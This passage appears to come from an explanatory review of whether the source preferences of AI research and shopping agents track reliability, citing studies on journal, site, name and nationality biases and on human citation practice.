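Human reference lists are also an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a model judge found that 51% of the papers people had cited were at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88% of those ranked highest by the best automated methods. The judge may, however, assess relevance in the same way as the automated methods. People also cite for reasons besides topic. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 7 to 10% of human authors' citations went to themselves or direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% for any model. A model that departs from human practice in this respect may be choosing better sources.

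### When a source preference is justified

A preference tracks reliability if it changes when there is reason to think a source is more or less reliable, but not when only irrelevant details change. Some preferences in these experiments pass at least part of this test. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, a difference that a fixed preference for famous names would not produce.

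Song and colleagues also found that the sites agents favoured tended to offer better results. Among the 20 most frequent sites in the search for papers, the correlation between how strongly agents preferred a site and the share of requirements its results met was 0.68. The agents seem to apply a rule that works on average, even when two results are equally good. However, a result can meet the requirements and still be inaccurate, and the study didn't check whether the favoured sites contained fewer errors.

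Other preferences are clearly unjustified. Alemohammad and colleagues assigned surnames at random, and these slightly affected which papers GPT-5 mini chose. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. All four agreed less with the same statements when the stated author was Chinese.

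Agents still have good reason to prefer some sources. A research agent can't verify every figure it reads, and a publisher's record is evidence about the ones it can't. Anthropic's guidance steering its agents away from content farms amounts to such a preference. An agent that treated all pages alike would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone can publish a page.

It is hard to decide which sources a model should prefer. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Preferring highly cited papers has a similar weakness, because a new paper that corrects a famous one starts with no citations.

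A source's reputation should also count for less once the agent can check the point directly. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same acceptable price to both products in a pair. The preference for the favoured shop fell by 3 to 28 points across the five models. But the models still chose that shop 59 to 94% of the time, so most of them kept a strong preference even when they had the price.
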